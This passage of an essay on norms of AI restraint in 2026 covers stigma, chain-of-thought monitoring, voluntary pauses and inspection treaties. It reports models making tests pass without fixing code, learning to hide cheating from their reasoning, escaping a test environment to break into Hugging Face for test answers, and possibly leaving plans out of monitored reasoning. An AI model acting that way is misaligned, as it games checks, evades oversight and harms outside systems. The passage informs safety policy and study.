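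The second step is much less certain, because people can want an industry regulated without shunning those who work in it. In the same poll, 73% of people wanted robust regulation of AI, but most people also want robust regulation of aeroplanes and don't shun pilots. A parent may think AI is moving too fast and still be proud of a daughter who works at Google.

Miller supports the third step with details about each resource. He says AI researchers are used to being admired, not hated, and could easily move to video games or cybersecurity, where the pay is good and nobody would call them evil. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI too, and a large company could be pressured to sell a small AI division that had damaged its reputation. Lawyers, banks and cloud computing firms might refuse AI companies as customers. Stigma wouldn't need to cut off all of these resources, because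 a company with plenty of money still can't train a model without chips.

Investors have kept funding AI developers so far. Anthropic's public share sale on November 19, 2026 raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). There is little evidence on whether outsiders' contempt has affected recruitment. A few researchers have resigned in protest, but that is different from being driven away by contempt. The more than 1,200 people who signed the July letter expressed their worries as employees of these companies.

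The fourth step is the weakest. Miller thinks a worldwide stigma would make a worldwide treaty possible, and that a treaty is probably impossible without the stigma. He points out that chemical weapons horrified people before governments banned them. But people in many countries had seen or heard about soldiers choking on gas. Nothing comparable has yet happened with AI, and a government that expected AI to strengthen its army could easily discourage people from condemning the engineers.

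### Who would leave, and who would stay

Stigma might also make AI companies more reckless. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers are careful about safety. If stigma drives out half of the careful researchers and a tenth of the others, only 20 of the remaining 74 are careful, so their share falls from 40 percent to 27 percent. The company will probably work more slowly, which is what Miller wants, but its next model could be more dangerous.

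Stigma could avoid this if it fell mainly on the most reckless companies, since careful researchers could then move to better ones. In 2025 Miller instead urged people to condemn everyone at the AI companies as evil, including the safety staff, whose work he considers a performance. A critic replied that people should call the work evil but usually not the worker, because the worker may still change her mind. An OpenAI safety researcher in the same discussion said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people making them. This is only one person's reaction, but it is consistent with the research on smokers who hid their habit from their doctors.

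People could also carry on in secret or ignore the disapproval. Pornography is a common example, because many people look down on the industry and it still makes a great deal of money. Miller replies that a pornographic film needs only a small crew and a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, whereas advanced AI takes many skilled people and an enormous amount of computing power. This is a good answer for now, but it would weaken if training got much cheaper. It also doesn't apply to a secret government project, which doesn't need private investors or a landlord's approval.

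Stigma could also silence the people best placed to warn others. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns in public. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They were worried about their employers' reaction, but contempt from outside could have a similar effect. An engineer who notices something alarming is less likely to mention it to a neighbour who thinks she belongs in prison. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated might keep quiet too, and some of them could be right.

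Disapproval can be mild. A university could decline to host a recruitment event for a company that had broken a safety promise, then invite it back once it had put things right. That would give the company a reason to improve without stigmatising everyone who works there.

### A rule about reading a model's reasoning

AI developers already have one professional norm that clearly concerns safety. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that reading this reasoning was a much better way to catch cheating than watching only what a model did. For example, a model asked to fix faulty software sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would make the tests pass without fixing anything.

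Training a model not to reason about cheating can teach it to hide its cheating. During training, a model tries many tasks and changes in whatever direction earns it higher scores. When the researchers also lowered its score for reasoning about cheating, it cheated somewhat less at first, but with more training it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Similarly, if a teacher who reads pupils' rough notes to catch copying began to give marks for honest-looking notes, pupils could learn to copy without showing it in their notes.

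OpenAI therefore recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of their most advanced models. Anthropic had said that it followed the same policy, according to a reaction quoted by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In July 2025, more than forty researchers from rival companies and other institutions published a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' reasoning.

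The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because a developer who notices bad reasoning and fixes the task that led to it may end up favouring models whose bad reasoning she didn't notice. Companies also have reasons to abandon the rule. Long reasoning takes more computing power, and because customers like to read the reasoning, a company is tempted to tidy it up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected new methods to make models more capable but their reasoning unreadable. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind, or coordinate, and he thought most would give it up. Mowshowitz was less pessimistic, because he thought customers would pay for a model they can trust. If he is right, the practice is only partly a shared custom, since a company would have some reason to keep it up even if its rivals didn't.

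### Breaking the rule by accident

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic has broken the rule at least twice through technical errors. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning.) In about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the scoring system could see the model's reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a separate, much smaller error. Anthropic also broke the rule with a still earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to follow it.

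Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks Anthropic could have caught the largest error by checking 100 random examples. If 8 percent of episodes were faulty, a sample of 100 would include at least one faulty episode more than 99.9 percent of the time. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Redwood estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable system for preventing such mistakes in a couple of weeks.

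Criticism seems to have been Anthropic's only punishment. Redwood named the company in its headline and called its processes inadequate, but also thanked it for reporting the errors and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. Nobody is known to have fined Anthropic, cancelled a contract or shunned its staff over the errors. Nobody seems to have criticised other companies for failing to criticise Anthropic either, so there was no sign of a metanorm.

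A mild response may be sensible, since outsiders knew about the errors only because Anthropic reported them. Suppose a company cares only about its reputation and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone would discover a breach it kept secret. It will confess only if the penalty for being caught hiding a breach is more than ten times the penalty for admitting one. Harsh criticism of companies that confess could therefore mean that outsiders learn of fewer breaches.

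The norm has some force, since companies report breaking it and others notice. But it has not yet held in the case Kokotajlo described, where a company would have to give up a much better model to keep the reasoning readable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic adds that following the norm wouldn't guarantee safety, because a sufficiently clever and deceptive model could leave its plans out of its reasoning.

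### Pauses with an obvious cause

A company may feel safer holding back when it sees its rivals do so, but it can just as easily copy their lack of restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The original pledge applied regardless of what competitors did, while the new position is much closer to that of a player in an assurance game who doubts that the others will cooperate.

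By August, the leading companies seemed to have slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. The slowdown looked like the sort of coordination Grace had in mind.

Much of the slowdown can be explained more simply by the developers' own security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning,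 a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer too, after disclosing that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

The government was responsible for other delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. A company that pauses because of its own emergency or because the government intervenes isn't following another developer's example. These pauses may still have made later restraint easier, because they showed that a leading company could hold back a model for a few weeks and survive.

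### Statements and one delay

On September 9, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules. He argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. Three days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four largest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of the month, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

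The speed of these responses suggests that the leaders imitated one another, but only in making statements. Once one of them had called for caution, silence might have looked reckless to the public, employees and members of Congress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

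On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better safeguards and a model whose behaviour more closely matched human values, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and related problems, and more than 100 other employees were moving too. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

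Anthropic's delay is the best example of voluntary restraint in 2026, because it didn't follow an accident or an order. Still, it is hard to tell how far Anthropic was following a norm. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The pressure may therefore have come from staff who had the same information as Amodei, rather than from other companies' expectations.

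Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view. The journalist Reed Albergotti suggests that slowing down would suit the leading companies, since each new model costs far more than the last. Tabarrok's and Albergotti's views both appear in UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article.

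Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although other good news about the company also came out that day. If slowing down saves money, companies may do it for longer, but then we would learn little from their restraint about the strength of norms.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as companies proved that they had reliable safeguards. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing, which would give companies another reason to keep its reasoning readable. Their response did not include a delay of their own. Jensen Huang disagreed that the industry needed to slow down at all. He heads the chip maker Nvidia, which would sell less equipment in a slowdown.

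### Why some people want inspections

MIRI's governance researchers don't think norms and promises would be enough. In November 2025 they published a draft international agreement under which a group of countries led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would track advanced chips and gather all but the smallest clusters of them in places that inspectors could monitor. The countries would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to verify. The researchers emphasize verification because they assume the parties won't trust one another.

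The race between Alice and Bob shows when they would be right. With Grace's original payoffs and a 50 percent chance of destruction, Alice should hold back only if she is at least 80 percent sure that Bob will. Suppose she starts out 50 percent sure, and that Bob would sign any statement and pass any inspection if he really will hold back. If he would do the same with probability *q* when he secretly plans to build, then after seeing him do it she should be 1/(1 + *q*) sure that he will hold back.

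| What Bob does | Chance that a Bob who plans to build would do it too | How sure Alice should be that he will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a public statement | 60% | 63% |
| Delays a project at some loss | 30% | 77% |
| Passes an inspection | 10% | 91% |

The percentages in the middle column are invented, but their order seems reasonable. A statement is easy to fake, a delay loses time and money, and a good inspection is hard to pass while cheating. In this example, only the inspection makes Alice sure enough to hold back.

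If she thinks that extinction would be ten times as bad, she needs to be only about 8 percent sure that Bob will hold back, so she would hold back even before he signed anything. The case for inspections therefore depends partly on how much leaders fear extinction compared with being overtaken. MIRI's researchers fear extinction far more than most governments appear to, so they have good reason to design an agreement for people who don't share their view.

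If competitors in the same country agree to slow down together, a court might also treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. American competition law generally lets a company copy a rival's decision as long as the two haven't agreed on it. Imitation is therefore legally safer than a private deal, although a law requiring everyone to slow down would remove the problem.

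### Norms before treaties

Most people who want norms of caution don't expect them to replace laws. Von Wendt would combine common knowledge with control of chips, Miller thinks that stigma would make laws possible, and the signatories of the July letter asked for government help. Amodei now says that only a law could make every company comply. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for leading AI developers, describes four ways to arrange a pause when a model shows dangerous abilities:

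- Each company decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
- Companies agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests all the companies' models, and they agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires companies to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

In 2026, the leading companies were somewhere between the first and second arrangements. Norms could help them reach the others. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Researchers who have worked under a voluntary rule also know where it fails, as Anthropic's mistakes with its models' reasoning showed. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to adopt their agreement, and open letters are one way to create that will.

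Voluntary measures might also delay a treaty. A government that has just praised companies for promising to police themselves may see less need for inspectors. This seems a real danger with the White House accord, which the companies can abandon whenever they like, but less so with the July letter, because its signatories said plainly that the tools for slowing down don't exist yet.

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If a competitor then delayed one of its models, without an accident or government order prompting it, that would be much better evidence of imitation than anything that happened in 2026.
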